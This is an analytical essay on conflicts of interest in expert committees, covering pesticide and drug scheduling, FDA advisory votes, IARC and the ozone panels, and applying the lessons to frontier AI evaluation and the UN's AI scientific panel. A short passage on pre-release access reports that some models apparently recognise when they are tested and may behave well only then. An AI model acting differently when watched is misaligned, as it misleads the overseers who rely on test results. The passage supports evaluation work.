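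India took its objections to the COP in April 2011. *India's Draft Statement on Endosulfan on behalf of Asia-Pacific region*, published by the Centre for Science and Environment, alleged "serious procedural violations" and selective use of data. It also argued that governments had not yet found the money to help poorer countries replace the nine chemicals listed in 2009. It asked the COP to defer the decision and deal with finance and the committee's procedures first.

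The COP listed endosulfan in Annex A. According to The Hindu, governments could claim five-year exemptions for particular crop-pest combinations, with a possible extension of five more years. Developing countries would receive financial help, and the POPRC would work with governments on alternatives. India did not get its deferral, but it got time and the promise of money. These answered its economic objections much better than its scientific ones. This division of labour was sensible, because a committee of chemists can judge whether an insecticide reaches the Arctic but has no money to offer and no authority to decide how quickly a country's farmers should bear the cost of change.

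### One cannabis recommendation out of six

Governments had a larger role in the outcome when WHO proposed changes to cannabis controls. The ECDD completed six recommendations in 2018. The CND postponed its decision twice, then accepted one of them in December 2020, by 27 votes to 25 with one abstention. That vote removed cannabis from Schedule IV of the 1961 treaty, which is for drugs that governments consider especially harmful and of little medical value. Cannabis remained in Schedule I, so the treaty still limits it to medical and scientific use.

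The CND did not adopt the other five recommendations. One concerned cannabidiol, a non-intoxicating compound in cannabis. It would have stated that cannabidiol preparations fall outside international control if they contain no more than 0.2 per cent of THC, the main intoxicating compound. Only six governments voted for it.

If one government had switched from yes to no on the recommendation that passed, the vote would have been tied and the proposal would have failed. One government's vote therefore mattered more here than any one expert's did in the endosulfan votes. The 1961 treaty requires only a simple majority of those voting, but the 1971 treaty requires two-thirds of the CND's 53 members, or 36 votes, so abstaining has the same effect as voting against.

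A government can reject a recommendation without rejecting the science behind it. It could accept that a cannabidiol product is harmless and still think a footnote with a fixed THC limit would be hard to enforce. But it could also vote no because the change would embarrass it at home, or yes because its companies hoped to export. Delegates vote as their governments instruct and don't have to explain why.

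### Why WHO left the coca leaf where it was

People in the Andes have chewed coca leaves and drunk them as tea for centuries. The leaf is also the raw material for cocaine, and the 1961 treaty lists both in Schedule I. In 2023 Bolivia asked WHO to review the leaf's status, and Colombia supported the request. The ECDD considered it in October 2025, and WHO then recommended keeping the leaf in Schedule I.

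WHO's main reason was that people can easily extract cocaine from the leaf, which meets the 1961 treaty's test of convertibility even if the leaf itself does little harm. WHO was also concerned that looser controls might increase the supply of cocaine when production was already growing.

Critics, including drug policy groups and defenders of Indigenous rights, replied that WHO's own review had found little evidence of serious harm from traditional use. They thought the committee had given too little weight to the leaf's cultural importance and to the rights of the people who use it. The two sides were partly answering different questions, since someone can agree that coca tea is fairly harmless and still conclude that the leaf meets the test of convertibility. The critics may do better to challenge the test itself, which governments wrote and the ECDD cannot change.

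Governments had much less power over this recommendation than over the cannabis ones. Under the 1961 treaty, the CND can change a schedule only in line with a WHO recommendation. It could reject WHO's proposed changes on cannabis, but it could not remove the coca leaf from its schedule once WHO had advised against doing so. Bolivia had already left the treaty and rejoined in 2013 with a reservation that allows traditional use of the leaf in its own territory.

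This makes a conflict of interest on the ECDD more serious when the committee recommends no change. A majority of governments could stop a new control proposed by a biased committee, but if the committee wrongly advised against a change, governments would have to wait for another review. The POPRC's rules offer more protection, because a Party can ask the COP to reopen a proposal that the committee has set aside twice. An AI committee would need a similar route if its members might have reasons to keep a system off the list.

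### What governments correct and what they let back in

Governments reviewing a committee's advice can give in to one country's objection, but they can also outvote it. In 2015 India opposed listing pentachlorophenol, a wood preservative, and questioned the POPRC's recommendation. The COP normally decides by consensus, but the treaty allows a three-quarters majority vote as a last resort. Governments used such a vote to list the chemical, according to PAN Asia Pacific (2015), a campaign group. The group also reported that some countries opposing new listings that year gave no justification based on the treaties' objectives.

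Governments can also address what the experts did not consider or could not decide, such as who will pay for alternatives. But commercial interests can re-enter at this stage, because companies can seek exemptions through their governments. If the state owns the company, the company's interests and the government's may be hard to separate.

The Rotterdam Convention, a related treaty on trade in hazardous chemicals, does not let governments settle disagreements about a listing by vote. Two weeks after the POPRC outvoted India in October 2008, the parties to the Rotterdam Convention met in Rome to consider endosulfan, which their own expert committee had recommended listing. A listing would have given importing countries information about the insecticide's risks and a say in whether to accept it, without banning it. *India isolated in Rome for playing into industry hands*, a strongly critical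 account, reported that India alone blocked the decision. The parties did not agree to list endosulfan until June 2011, two months after the Stockholm listing, according to a notice republished by Pick-upau (2011).

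## Whether company ties change what expert committees conclude

Every endosulfan vote in the POPRC would have had the same result without India's member, but a few votes on one insecticide are weak evidence about company ties in general. The ECDD and the SAB provide even less evidence, since the ECDD is not allowed to vote on scientific questions and the SAB only gives advice. Better data come from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which asks committees of outside experts whether to approve drugs. An official reads out the members' financial ties at the start of a meeting, and members often vote yes or no in public, so researchers can check whether members with ties vote differently.

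### Small differences in FDA votes

*Financial Conflict of Interest Disclosure* (2006), by Peter Lurie and colleagues, examined 221 meetings of the FDA's drug committees from 2001 to 2004. At least one voting participant declared a conflict at 73 per cent of the meetings, most often over consulting work or investments. Only 1 per cent of members' appearances led to recusal. Lurie worked for Public Citizen, a consumer group that had threatened to sue the FDA over disclosure in 2001, so the study came from one side of the debate.

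Seventy-six of the meetings had a usable yes-or-no vote on a particular drug. Committees with a larger share of conflicted members were no more likely to favour the drug. The researchers then recounted the votes without those members. The result became less favourable to the drug at 31 meetings, more favourable at eight and no different at four. Much of this shift may reflect arithmetic rather than bias. If a committee backs a drug by ten votes to none and two of the ten have conflicts, removing them cuts the margin to eight, even though they voted as their colleagues did. The recount did not reverse the result at any meeting.

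A better test compares members with and without ties at the same meeting. Using this comparison, Lurie and colleagues found that members with any company tie were 1.10 times as likely to vote for the drug (95 per cent confidence interval 1.03 to 1.17). If half the members without ties voted yes, about 55 per cent of those with ties would. They wrote that each person with a conflict made the meeting 10 per cent more likely to favour the drug. That overstates the result, because the figure describes individuals' votes, not the outcomes of meetings.

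The difference came from ties to competitors. Members with a tie to a rival company were 1.20 times as likely to vote for the drug, although the rival would presumably have preferred a rejection. Members with a tie to the sponsor, the company seeking approval, were 0.74 times as likely to vote for it. That estimate comes from only 11 meetings, and its confidence interval ran from 0.39 to 1.39, so it is compatible with a substantial bias in either direction.

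The researchers checked these results with 100,000 simulations in which each conflicted member voted yes with the same probability as the unconflicted members at that meeting. On that assumption, members with ties to competitors would be expected to cast about 29.5 favourable votes in total. They actually cast 36, just above the simulated range of 23.5 to 34.5. That range is probably too narrow, because the method treats the voting rate of a few unconflicted members as exactly known.

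Committee members with conflicts of interest can decide an outcome, as they did at a 2005 meeting on three painkillers known as COX-2 inhibitors. Members who had received consulting fees from the makers cast 93 per cent of their votes in favour of the drugs, compared with 56 per cent for members without conflicts. Without the conflicted members, the committee would have recommended taking two of the three drugs off the market. The meeting took place after the study period and became well known because newspapers noticed the pattern, so it is not evidence of how often this happens.

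### Ties to one company and ties to several

A committee member who advises only the sponsor may behave differently from one who advises many companies. *Revisiting Financial Conflicts of Interest in FDA Advisory Committees* (Pham-Kanter, 2014) found that members with ties solely to the sponsor were more likely to vote in its favour. The data covered 15,739 votes by 1,379 members on 1,168 questions, at 379 meetings between 1997 and 2011.

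Pham-Kanter reports odds ratios, which compare two groups' odds of voting yes (the chance of a yes divided by the chance of a no). The odds for members with financial interests only in the sponsor were 1.49 times those for members with no ties (p = 0.03). If members without ties were evenly split, about 60 per cent of the sponsor-only group would vote yes. For members who sat on advisory boards only for the sponsor, the odds were 4.97 times those for members with no ties (p = 0.005), so about 83 per cent would vote yes under the same assumption.

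Members with interests in both the sponsor and its competitors had an odds ratio of 1.16 (p = 0.48), a difference that chance could easily produce. This makes sense because an expert who works for five companies loses little if one company's drug fails. Someone on a single company's advisory board may have helped plan the trials that the committee is judging. Pham-Kanter told Relias Media that "Not all ties are alike" and that simply counting them would lose "some good along with the bad".

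The figures for one company and for several, 1.49 and 1.16, are fairly close, and a rough calculation from the reported p-values suggests that chance could explain the difference. The advisory-board result is much larger, but it is probably based on fewer people.

### Why the cause stays open

A company that wants a cardiologist for its advisory board will probably choose one who already thinks well of its drug. If she later votes for the drug on an expert committee, she might have done so without the fee, or the fee and the friendly meetings that came with it might have changed her mind. Her vote is the same either way, so to tell the two apart, researchers would need to follow the same experts before and after they took company work, or assign the work at random.

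Expertise also complicates the comparison. *Experts and Financial Ties*, a 2016 conference paper on the FDA committees, notes that ties to industry may go together with expertise. If companies hire the people who know most about a class of drugs, those people could vote differently from other members because they understand the evidence better.

The FDA's screening also affects the figures, probably by making ties look less harmful. At the time of Lurie's study, the agency automatically excluded anyone who had invested more than US$100,000, or more than 15 per cent of their net worth, in an affected company. Both studies therefore measure only the ties that the agency allowed, and larger ties might have larger effects.

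Later work has not settled the matter. *Conflicts of Interest on Committees of Experts* (Cooper and Golec, 2019) found a weak positive relation between conflicts and votes for approval under the FDA's narrow definition of a conflict, but a negative relation under a broader definition, so it gives little support to either side. *Association of Appearance of Conflicts of Interest With Voting Behavior* (Xu, Emenanjo and colleagues, 2017) found no association between votes and lesser ties that might only appear to compromise a member.

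Cooper and Golec also studied what happened after Congress in effect excluded conflicted members. Members' average expertise fell sharply, and votes for approval rose. This is the best evidence that exclusion has a drawback, and it suggests that less expert members may find it harder to object to a company's case. But the study compares two periods, and the drugs or the political mood may have changed between them.

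In an earlier paper, the same two researchers compared committee votes with what investors expected and with what the FDA decided. *Conflicts of Interest on FDA's Advisory Committees Don't Matter Much, Paper Finds* (Gaffney, 2015) reports that committees with conflicted members produced only 42 per cent of the approvals that surprised investors, although they made up most of the sample. These committees favoured 70.0 per cent of drugs, compared with 69.1 per cent for the others. Neither benchmark is very reassuring, because investors who expected conflicted members to help a drug would not be surprised when they did, and the FDA had heard the committee's advice before deciding.

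*Conflicts of Interest in United States Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committees* (Gentilini, Raymakers and Rand, 2026) reviews 18 studies and describes the evidence on members' votes as mixed. That seems right for ties in general. Some ties could still matter, because a broad average can hide a strong effect among the few people who work closely with one company.

### People who speak but do not vote

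The same review found a much clearer pattern among members of the public who address the committees. Those with financial ties were consistently more likely to support the drug, with odds ratios between 3.0 and 6.1.

These ratios look very large partly because most speakers support the drug anyway. HealthDay's *Most Speakers at FDA Advisory Committee Meetings Support Drug Approval* describes a study in which 82 per cent of speakers supported approval, and those who disclosed conflicts were 11 per cent more likely to do so. If 80 per cent of people without ties support a drug and 89 per cent of people with ties do, the odds of support roughly double, although the percentages differ by only nine points.

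Companies also influence whom the committee hears. Lurie and colleagues counted 47 cases in which a sponsor had flown a speaker to the meeting. A patient who recovered on the drug and whose flight was paid for may be telling the truth, but the committee still gets a misleading picture if nobody covers travel for patients who got worse.

Some company ties are indirect. *Prevalence of ties to industry-funded organizations among patient and consumer representatives* (Kanter and Mankowitz, 2026) examined the representatives whom the FDA appoints to speak for patients and consumers. At 38 per cent of 234 voting meetings between 2013 and 2022, at least one representative was active in an advocacy group that took money from a pharmaceutical company. At 11 per cent, the group had taken money from the sponsor itself. The representatives often did not mention these groups at the meeting. They could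 have listed them on the FDA's disclosure form under "Other Involvements", but that section takes up about 2 per cent of the form and does not mention advocacy groups. The study measured how common the ties were, but not whether they changed votes.

For a body like the POPRC, where observers speak in debates and help revise drafts, the findings on speakers may be more useful than those on voters. They don't show that company speakers persuade anybody, but they do support asking every observer about funding, which the Stockholm Convention's application form does not do.

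### From drug approvals to treaty listings

An FDA committee usually judges one company's drug, and the company's rivals may lose if it succeeds. When a treaty committee considers banning a chemical, all of its makers stand to lose, while the makers of substitutes stand to gain. An expert who advises three manufacturers of the same flame retardant therefore has ties to three companies with the same interest in avoiding a ban. Pham-Kanter's more reassuring result for people with ties to several companies might not apply to such an expert.

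The FDA studies would also miss the influence of a member who delays a consensus, as one did at the POPRC over dicofol. They compare votes cast after discussion, so they could miss the influence of a conflicted member who had persuaded everyone else. They also measure only commercial ties, so they cannot show how a member from a ministry would vote under pressure from her government.

The lesson that carries over best is that the kind of tie matters. A current advisory role for the one company under review deserves much more concern than a past lecture fee or work spread across an industry. American Action Forum's *Federal Advisory Committees* reports that FDA leaders have said they want to move away from asking outside experts to vote on individual drugs, so more data of this type may be hard to get.

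### IARC's invited specialists

The World Health Organization's International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC) convenes working groups of scientists to decide whether substances can cause cancer. In the early 2000s critics, including its former director Lorenzo Tomatis, complained that industry had too much influence on these evaluations. IARC now has a separate role, the invited specialist, for experts whose knowledge the group needs but who have a conflict of interest.

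Invited specialists can answer questions and join the discussion, but they may not chair the meeting, draft the text on the cancer evidence or take part in the evaluation. A manufacturer's chemist could therefore explain how workers are exposed to a solvent, but the other scientists would decide whether it causes cancer. Jennifer Sass of the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, urged the US government to adopt similar rules in *Credibility of Scientists* (2006).

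Supporters say the arrangement keeps specialists' knowledge while removing their conflicts of interest from the decision. That is plausible, but nobody has run the same evaluation with and without conflicted members to see whether the conclusion changes. An invited specialist can still persuade the people who decide, as can a POPRC member limited to observer status.

The best-known dispute about an invited specialist concerned a tie to campaigners. In March 2015 an IARC working group classified glyphosate, the active ingredient of Monsanto's weedkiller Roundup, as probably carcinogenic to humans. Christopher Portier, a retired US government scientist, attended in that role because he worked part-time for the Environmental Defense Fund, a campaign group. Soon after the meeting he became a paid consultant to lawyers whose clients blamed glyphosate for their cancer. Monsanto's defenders presented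 this as evidence of bias. Portier replied that he had taken no part in the classification.

The rule worked on that point, because IARC had identified Portier's conflict and kept him out of the evaluation. But the rule covered only the meeting. Portier had also chaired the advisory group that in 2014 recommended glyphosate for review, and a ban on drafting and voting does not prevent influence over the agenda. The rule also did not stop anyone from taking paid work on the same subject afterwards.

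Later in 2015 the European Food Safety Authority concluded that glyphosate was unlikely to pose a cancer hazard to humans. Critics of each body have blamed its conclusion on conflicts of interest. But the two bodies also used different evidence. The European regulators considered unpublished company studies, while IARC relies on publicly available evidence. This protects IARC from claims nobody can check, but it may also exclude sound studies.

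### Industry engineers on the ozone panels

Governments made nearly the opposite choice under the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Its Technology and Economic Assessment Panel and several technical committees advise governments on which uses of the chemicals have workable substitutes. Many members have been engineers from companies that made or used them. Members serve in a personal capacity and must disclose their interests, and a conflict of interest can exclude them from work on a particular matter.

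The panels' early work on solvents is the main argument for this model. Electronics companies used a chlorofluorocarbon (CFC) to clean circuit boards, and in the late 1980s many people thought the companies could not do without it. Engineers from those companies tested alternatives and found that they could clean the boards with water-based processes, or change the soldering so that the boards needed no cleaning. Edward Parson, who wrote a history of the treaty, credits the panels with bringing out technical knowledge that governments could not have obtained on their own. In 1987 governments agreed only to halve CFC production, but by 1992 industrialised countries had agreed to end it by 1996, apart from essential uses.

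The panels don't deserve all the credit, because evidence about the Antarctic ozone hole was getting stronger in the same years and chemical companies were developing substitutes. The companies that used the solvent also had no particular reason to defend it. They sold computers and telephones and expected to need a replacement soon, so engineers who learned about one at a panel meeting were helping their employers.

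Methyl bromide, which farmers used to kill soil pests before planting strawberries, tomatoes and other crops, was a harder case. Industrialised countries agreed to give it up by 2005, except for critical uses that had no feasible alternative. A technical committee assessed each government's requests for exemptions, and its members included people with ties to the fumigation business. The United States asked for large exemptions for its growers and disputed the committee's view of how well the alternatives worked. Governments failed to agree on the amounts in 2003 and held an extra meeting in March 2004. They revised the committee's working procedures later that year.

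Some of the disagreement had a technical basis, since an alternative that works in one soil or climate may fail in another. But growers who could still buy methyl bromide had little to gain from proof that they could manage without it, while companies that sold alternatives had much to gain. Members with practical experience were likely to have a stake on one side or the other. The dispute slowed the phase-out, but the exempted amounts still fell steeply over the following decade.

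IARC and the ozone panels also answer different questions. IARC assesses whether a substance can cause cancer, which university scientists can often judge as well as a manufacturer can. The ozone panels assess whether a factory or farm can do without a chemical, which the people who run factories and farms usually know more about. The POPRC has to answer both kinds of question, first in the risk profile and then in the risk management evaluation, with the same members and conflict rules.

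### Exclusion or balance

Governments agreed in 2022 to create another scientific body, a UN panel on chemicals, waste and pollution, and its design revived an old argument about company scientists. Schäffer, Groh and colleagues (2023), in *Conflicts of Interest in the Assessment of Chemicals, Waste, and Pollution*, argued that experts with a conflict of interest should be allowed to attend as observers but not to write assessments or take part in decisions, and that an independent team should audit the panel's work. Craig Barrow of Dow Chemical and James Conrad of the American Chemistry Council, a trade association, had argued for disclosure and balanced panels in US advisory bodies. They wrote in *Assessing the Reliability and Credibility of Industry Science and Scientists* (2005) that industry scientists should be eligible on the same terms as any others.

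Barrow and Conrad agree with Schäffer and colleagues that a real conflict of interest generally disqualifies an expert. Barrow and Conrad give the example of an employee asked to review a government assessment of a product that earns their company significant revenue. But Barrow and Conrad would make an exception when the need for the person's services outweighs the conflict. Schäffer and colleagues oppose this. They point out that the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) has a similar exception for "exceptional circumstances" and has included industry authors in its reports, and they want the new panel to avoid that.

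Much of their evidence concerns company research rather than company experts on committees. In one comparison of 39 studies of the weedkiller atrazine, half of the industry-sponsored studies found no harm to animals' reproduction or development, compared with 18 per cent of the others. Pesticide companies failed to give European authorities nine of 35 studies on the developing nervous system, and seven of the nine could have changed the outcome of an assessment. Sass cites a review of 115 studies of bisphenol A, a chemical used in plastics, in which more than 90 per cent of the government-funded studies found effects at low doses and none of the industry-funded ones did.

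These figures seriously weaken Barrow and Conrad's argument that standard laboratory practices, peer review, reporting duties and the fear of lawsuits keep company research honest. Those safeguards evidently did not stop companies from withholding the nine pesticide studies. But a committee can distrust a company's study without concluding that every scientist the company has paid will vote the wrong way. The FDA votes are more direct evidence of how company ties affect voting, and they show a mostly small effect.

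Schäffer and colleagues also reject the argument that companies must take part in the assessments because they hold the data. They say much of that data is confidential or of poor quality. In a European evaluation, only one of 1,932 company dossiers on high-volume chemicals met every data requirement. Schäffer and colleagues argue that the panel will mostly need other information, such as measurements of chemicals in people and wildlife. However, their list of what it will need includes production and use volumes, which companies know best.

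Their reply that companies can share data as observers is still convincing. A committee seat would not make a company hand over its data, and an employee on the committee would normally have no right to reveal her employer's secrets. The POPRC's trouble getting information from industry is a reason to require companies to supply it.

The argument about expertise is harder to answer. The Tan Sheet's *Advisory Committees Free Of Conflicts May Be Unfeasible, FDA Review Says* reports that an FDA-commissioned review concluded that conflict-free committees would be expensive and slow to assemble, and perhaps impossible in some fields. Lurie and colleagues answered this kind of claim with their own finding that seven of the FDA's 16 drug committees had kept conflicts at or below 20 per cent of appearances. On the committee for stomach and bowel drugs, members with conflicts cast about 32 per cent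 of the votes in the late 1990s and 10 per cent between 2016 and 2020, according to *Characteristics and conflicts of interest at Food and Drug Administration Gastrointestinal Drug Advisory Committee meetings*. So an agency that tries can cut conflicts a good deal. Whether it can do so without losing knowledge depends on how many independent experts the field has, and medicine has many university hospitals to draw on.

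### The reply to "everyone has interests"

Defenders of company scientists often say that academics and campaigners have interests too. Barrow and Conrad call bias unavoidable and say that a panel should balance its members' views instead of excluding people for holding them. They applied this argument to Sass, whose employer had received a US$210,000 grant for a campaign to remove industry-funded scientists from government advisory boards. Sass replied that she, her employer and her funders had no financial stake in regulating toxic chemicals, but she admitted a bias towards protecting health.

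Öberg and Scheringer (2024), in *Everyone has interests*, reply that an interest becomes a conflict only when it competes with the interests of the organisation the expert advises. A researcher who loves publicity can still help the panel if her work is good, but a chief executive has a duty to shareholders and employees that can directly oppose the panel's purpose. They add that a conflict does not imply wrongdoing, and that personal honesty is not enough because people tend to overestimate their own neutrality. They also want panels to include scientists with different theories and methods, which is close to the balance that Barrow and Conrad ask for.

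This rebuts the cruder version of the claim, that nobody should be excluded because everyone has interests. But Öberg and Scheringer's definition is weak because it depends on the organisation's purpose. If that purpose is to prevent pollution, a campaigner who wants more chemicals banned has no conflict almost by definition, while an industry scientist nearly always has one. Yet a listing committee has to apply the treaty's criteria impartially, and campaign work can make that harder too, as India's 2008 proposal to the POPRC implied. Stockholm University's policy brief *Conflicts of Interest in the Assessment of Chemicals, Waste and Pollution* (2023), by several of the same scientists, has a better test, which is whether the expert could gain materially in a way that conflicts with "the impartial investigation of the scientific question".

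Under that test, a campaigner with no money at stake has no conflict of interest, but a committee could reasonably keep her from drafting a document on a chemical she has campaigned against. In *Key Principles for the Intergovernmental Science–Policy Panel on Chemicals and Waste*, Ågerstrand, Arinaitwe and colleagues (2023) propose that campaign groups and companies both attend as observers. They would let government scientists serve as independent experts, although they acknowledge that governments may not allow those scientists to contradict official policy.

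Any definition leaves some borderline cases. Two of Schäffer's co-authors disclosed paid work for Sudoc, a company that one of them co-founded, in an article that declares no competing financial interest. Nothing suggests that these ties affected the argument, but somebody has to decide whether such ties count, and the expert concerned is poorly placed to do it.

An independent auditor could make that decision, and Schäffer and colleagues propose two kinds of audit. One would check whether the panel had followed its conflict rules. The other would check whether its reports were impartial and scientifically sound, with reports chosen at random or in rotation to limit delay. The first seems useful and fairly cheap. *FDA Advisory Committees* (2026), a report by the US Congress's audit office, the GAO, found that even the FDA, after decades of dealing with company ties, has not finalised its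 guidance on how to decide whether a financial conflict exists and does not tell the public how it makes these decisions. The second is more doubtful. Auditors would need to know about flame retardants to judge whether a report on them was scientifically sound, so they would have to come from the same small group of experts as the panel.

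## Where knowledge of frontier AI sits and how present AI panels treat company ties

Private companies produced 91 per cent of the notable AI models of 2025, according to the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026). A medicines regulator can look to university hospitals for experts without company ties, because doctors there use the drugs that companies sell. Universities are a weaker source of such experts for frontier AI, because very few organisations can afford to train the most capable models.

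Frontier developers hold three things that a committee would need. They employ many of the people who understand these models, decide who may test a model before its release, and keep the records of how they trained it and what went wrong. People can change jobs and a company can let outsiders run tests, but a committee could see the company's records only if the company shared them or a law compelled it to.

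### Who builds the leading models

Institutions in the United States produced 59 notable models in 2025, those in China produced 35 and those in the rest of the world produced 13, according to the same United Nations report. The United States also had 75 per cent of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters, and China had 15 per cent. Many notable models are well behind the frontier, and frontier development is probably even more concentrated. If governments filled an AI committee by regional quota, as they fill the POPRC, most would have no domestic frontier developer to recruit from.

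These figures show who can build the models, but people who can't build them may still be able to judge them. A toxicologist can measure a flame retardant in seals without having manufactured it, and a security researcher can find out whether a model writes working malware without knowing how to train one. Outsiders have more trouble with questions about causes. If a committee asked whether an inexpensive change to the training method would remove a dangerous ability, most of the people who had tried such changes would be inside the companies.

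### The people

*The Growing Influence of Industry in AI Research*, a 2023 article in the journal Science, reported that nearly 70 per cent of new AI PhDs in North America took jobs in industry in 2020, up from 21 per cent in 2004. Those figures are several years old, and they count jobs across all of industry, including banks, not just at frontier developers. The remaining 30 per cent would be more than enough to fill a committee of 30 if they had the relevant knowledge.

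Academics may also have company ties. *The hazard of industry influence on the independent scientific panel* (2024), a letter from the Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL) to the European Commission, cites a study by Mohamed and Moustafa Abdalla of tenure-track AI faculty at four leading North American universities. They found that more than half of those who disclosed their funding had received support from large technology companies. This figure doesn't distinguish one small grant from money that keeps a laboratory open, so it shows that ties are common but not how strong they are.

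Company funding can also affect what academics know. Oweke, who negotiated on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries, argues in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that it skews research towards commercial applications and away from effects on society. If he is right, a committee could exclude everyone with a company grant and still find that nobody had studied some of its questions.

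Former employees of frontier developers are an obvious alternative to current ones. They know how the companies work and no longer answer to them, though they may still own shares. But their knowledge quickly goes out of date. Top scores on Humanity's Last Exam, a difficult test of 2,500 questions, rose from 8 to 45 per cent in 16 months, according to the United Nations report. A researcher who left a frontier developer four years ago has never worked on anything like its current models, whereas a chemist who has been away from a pesticide manufacturer for that long probably still understands its product.

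### Access to models before release

Anyone with an account can test a model that is on sale, but a committee deciding whether to control a model would want to test it before its release. The committee might also want to test a version without the usual safeguards, to find out what the model could do if someone removed them.

Some tests need access to a model's internal activity, the numbers it computes while it works. The United Nations report describes a classifier, a small program that reads this activity and predicts whether the model is being honest. Researchers cannot run it through an ordinary account, so outsiders could use it on a closed model only if the company gave trusted evaluators deeper access. The check matters because some models can apparently recognise that they are being tested, and a model that behaves well only during tests could mislead anyone who sees only its answers.

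Developers of open-weight models publish the weights, the numbers that determine how a model responds, so a university with enough computing power can examine and modify such a model without permission. It still can't reproduce the model, because the training data usually remain private.

### The records

Companies' biggest advantage over outsiders is their records of training, testing and incidents. The United Nations report finds that companies largely design the safety tests used to evaluate them, and that government experts mainly see the test data developers choose to share. The law requires some disclosure, but developers set their own thresholds for when a model is too dangerous to release, and no standard outside check exists.

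The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology maintain databases of AI incidents, and providers of high-risk systems in the European Union will have to report serious incidents. These records work best for harm that people outside the company notice, such as a fraud or a wrongful arrest. If a model misbehaves during internal testing, the databases will not include the incident unless the company discloses it.

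Company records on how people use a model have no good substitute either. A developer can see, in aggregate, how often users ask for help with a particular kind of attack, but no common standard exists for sharing this data without exposing users' private conversations. Developers of open-weight models lack such records themselves, since people can run copies on their own machines.

An employee on a committee would help fill these gaps only if her employer let her discuss what she had seen. The POPRC has the same difficulty with company data on chemical uses.

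### What outside evaluators need from companies

Several kinds of organisation outside the AI companies already test frontier models. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, tests models for dangerous abilities, in some cases before release. METR, a non-profit research group in California, measures the length of the tasks AI systems can complete on their own. Universities develop new test methods and do much of the work on social effects.

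The government institute is publicly funded, but its early access to models has depended on voluntary agreements with companies. It also recruits from those companies, including Geoffrey Irving, who joined in 2024 to lead its research after working at Google DeepMind and OpenAI. METR's founder, Beth Barnes, also worked at OpenAI. METR does not take payment from companies for its evaluations, but it has accepted model access and free computing credits from them.

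These ties do not mean that evaluators soften their findings. Former employees have founded or led some of the work most critical of these companies, and someone who has seen a laboratory's internal testing knows which questions to ask. The main risk to evaluators' independence is that they depend on the companies for access. An evaluator who publishes a harsh report may worry that the company will not invite her back for the next model, even if nobody has threatened anything.

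Funding can create a less visible tie. Epoch AI, a non-profit research group, produced FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems that the UN report uses to show how fast AI is improving. OpenAI paid for the work and had access to most of the problems, but Epoch AI disclosed this only after it had released the benchmark. Other laboratories did not have this advantage when their models were tested on the same problems. The scores may well be sound, but an expert who relies on them should know who funded the benchmark.

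Government programmes can mix public and company money. The AI Security Institute's Alignment Project, which funds research on keeping AI systems under control, had £27 million by February 2026 from government, industry and philanthropic partners. Kahl (2026), in *One Expert, Many Seats*, a blog post about overlapping advisory roles, reports that the programme was then funding 60 projects. A professor with one of these grants could honestly call it government funding, although some of the programme's money came from industry.

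In September 2026 two frontier developers voluntarily promised outsiders much closer access. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* that outside evaluators work embedded in the companies. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for its competitors, and Sam Altman said that OpenAI would do the same. An embedded evaluator could see how a company reaches a decision as well as the test results it later publishes. Whether that would help a committee depends on who chooses the evaluators, who pays them and whether they may report a finding that the company wants to keep private.

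### Seats on the UN's AI panel

No current AI panel lists items for treaty control. The panels described here write reports or advise officials, so a member with a company tie has less power to protect a product than a POPRC member would. The panels still show which company ties governments accept when they need AI experts.

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025. Under the Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), the Panel has 40 members, who serve for three years in a personal capacity. They review existing research on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI and publish one summary report a year. The reports can inform policy but may not prescribe it, and military AI is outside the Panel's scope. The resolution gives the Panel no right to demand documents or models from companies.

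According to the United Nations' *Newly Appointed Panel on Artificial Intelligence Will Provide Rigorous, Independent, Scientific Insight*, the UN ran an open call that attracted more than 2,600 candidates, and the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), UNESCO and the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies reviewed them. The Secretary-General then recommended a single list of 40, which governments approved in the General Assembly in February 2026 rather than choosing the members one by one.

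The vote was 117 to two, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*. Paraguay and the United States voted against. The American delegate said the Panel exceeded the UN's mandate and complained about the "nontransparent way" it was chosen, the Inquirer reported.

The table sorts the members by the main employer in the United Nations' *Panel Members*.

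| Main employer | Members |
|---|---|
| University | 26 |
| Company | 7 |
| Public research body or programme | 3 |
| Non-profit health organisation | 1 |
| News organisation | 1 |
| No current employer given | 2 |

The seven company members work for Microsoft, Google DeepMind, Meta, Salesforce, the Russian bank Sberbank, the Spanish software firm Multiverse Computing and CoastGIS, whose chief executive is the member from Cabo Verde. Oweke counts the members from the first four companies as employees of large American technology firms. Nobody on the list works for OpenAI or Anthropic.

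Companies therefore employ about 18 per cent of the Panel, compared with one of the SAB's 25 members in 2023. One possible reason is that only governments can nominate SAB members, whereas the UN accepted applications to the Panel from anyone, and some of the company scientists who applied were selected. But AI also has far more of its experts in companies than chemical defence does, so the selection rule may not be the main reason.

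As on the SAB, some members have company ties that a list of employers would not show. Jian Wang directs Zhejiang Lab, a Chinese research institute, and earlier founded Alibaba Cloud. Vukosi Marivate of the University of Pretoria co-founded the company Lelapa AI, and Piotr Sankowski, a Polish professor, co-founded MIM Solutions. Tuka Alhanai leads research at New York University's Abu Dhabi campus and is a founding partner of an AI services firm.

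The resolution bars UN employees from the Panel but not employees of AI companies. It allows up to two members with the same nationality or affiliation, so a frontier developer could apparently have two, as Princeton University and ETH Zurich each do. The UN lists only two members under the United States, but six members work mainly at American universities, so the nationality limit does little to spread members across employers.

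Government ties have caused trouble too. According to Digital Watch, Ukraine, which abstained in the vote, raised a possible conflict of interest over an expert nominated by Russia. Digital Watch does not name the expert, but the only member listed under Russia is Andrei Neznamov, a managing director at Sberbank, which the Russian state controls. He also chairs Russia's national commission on AI ethics. Company and government interests are difficult to separate in his position, much as they were for India's state-owned pesticide factory at the POPRC.

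### What UN Panel members disclose

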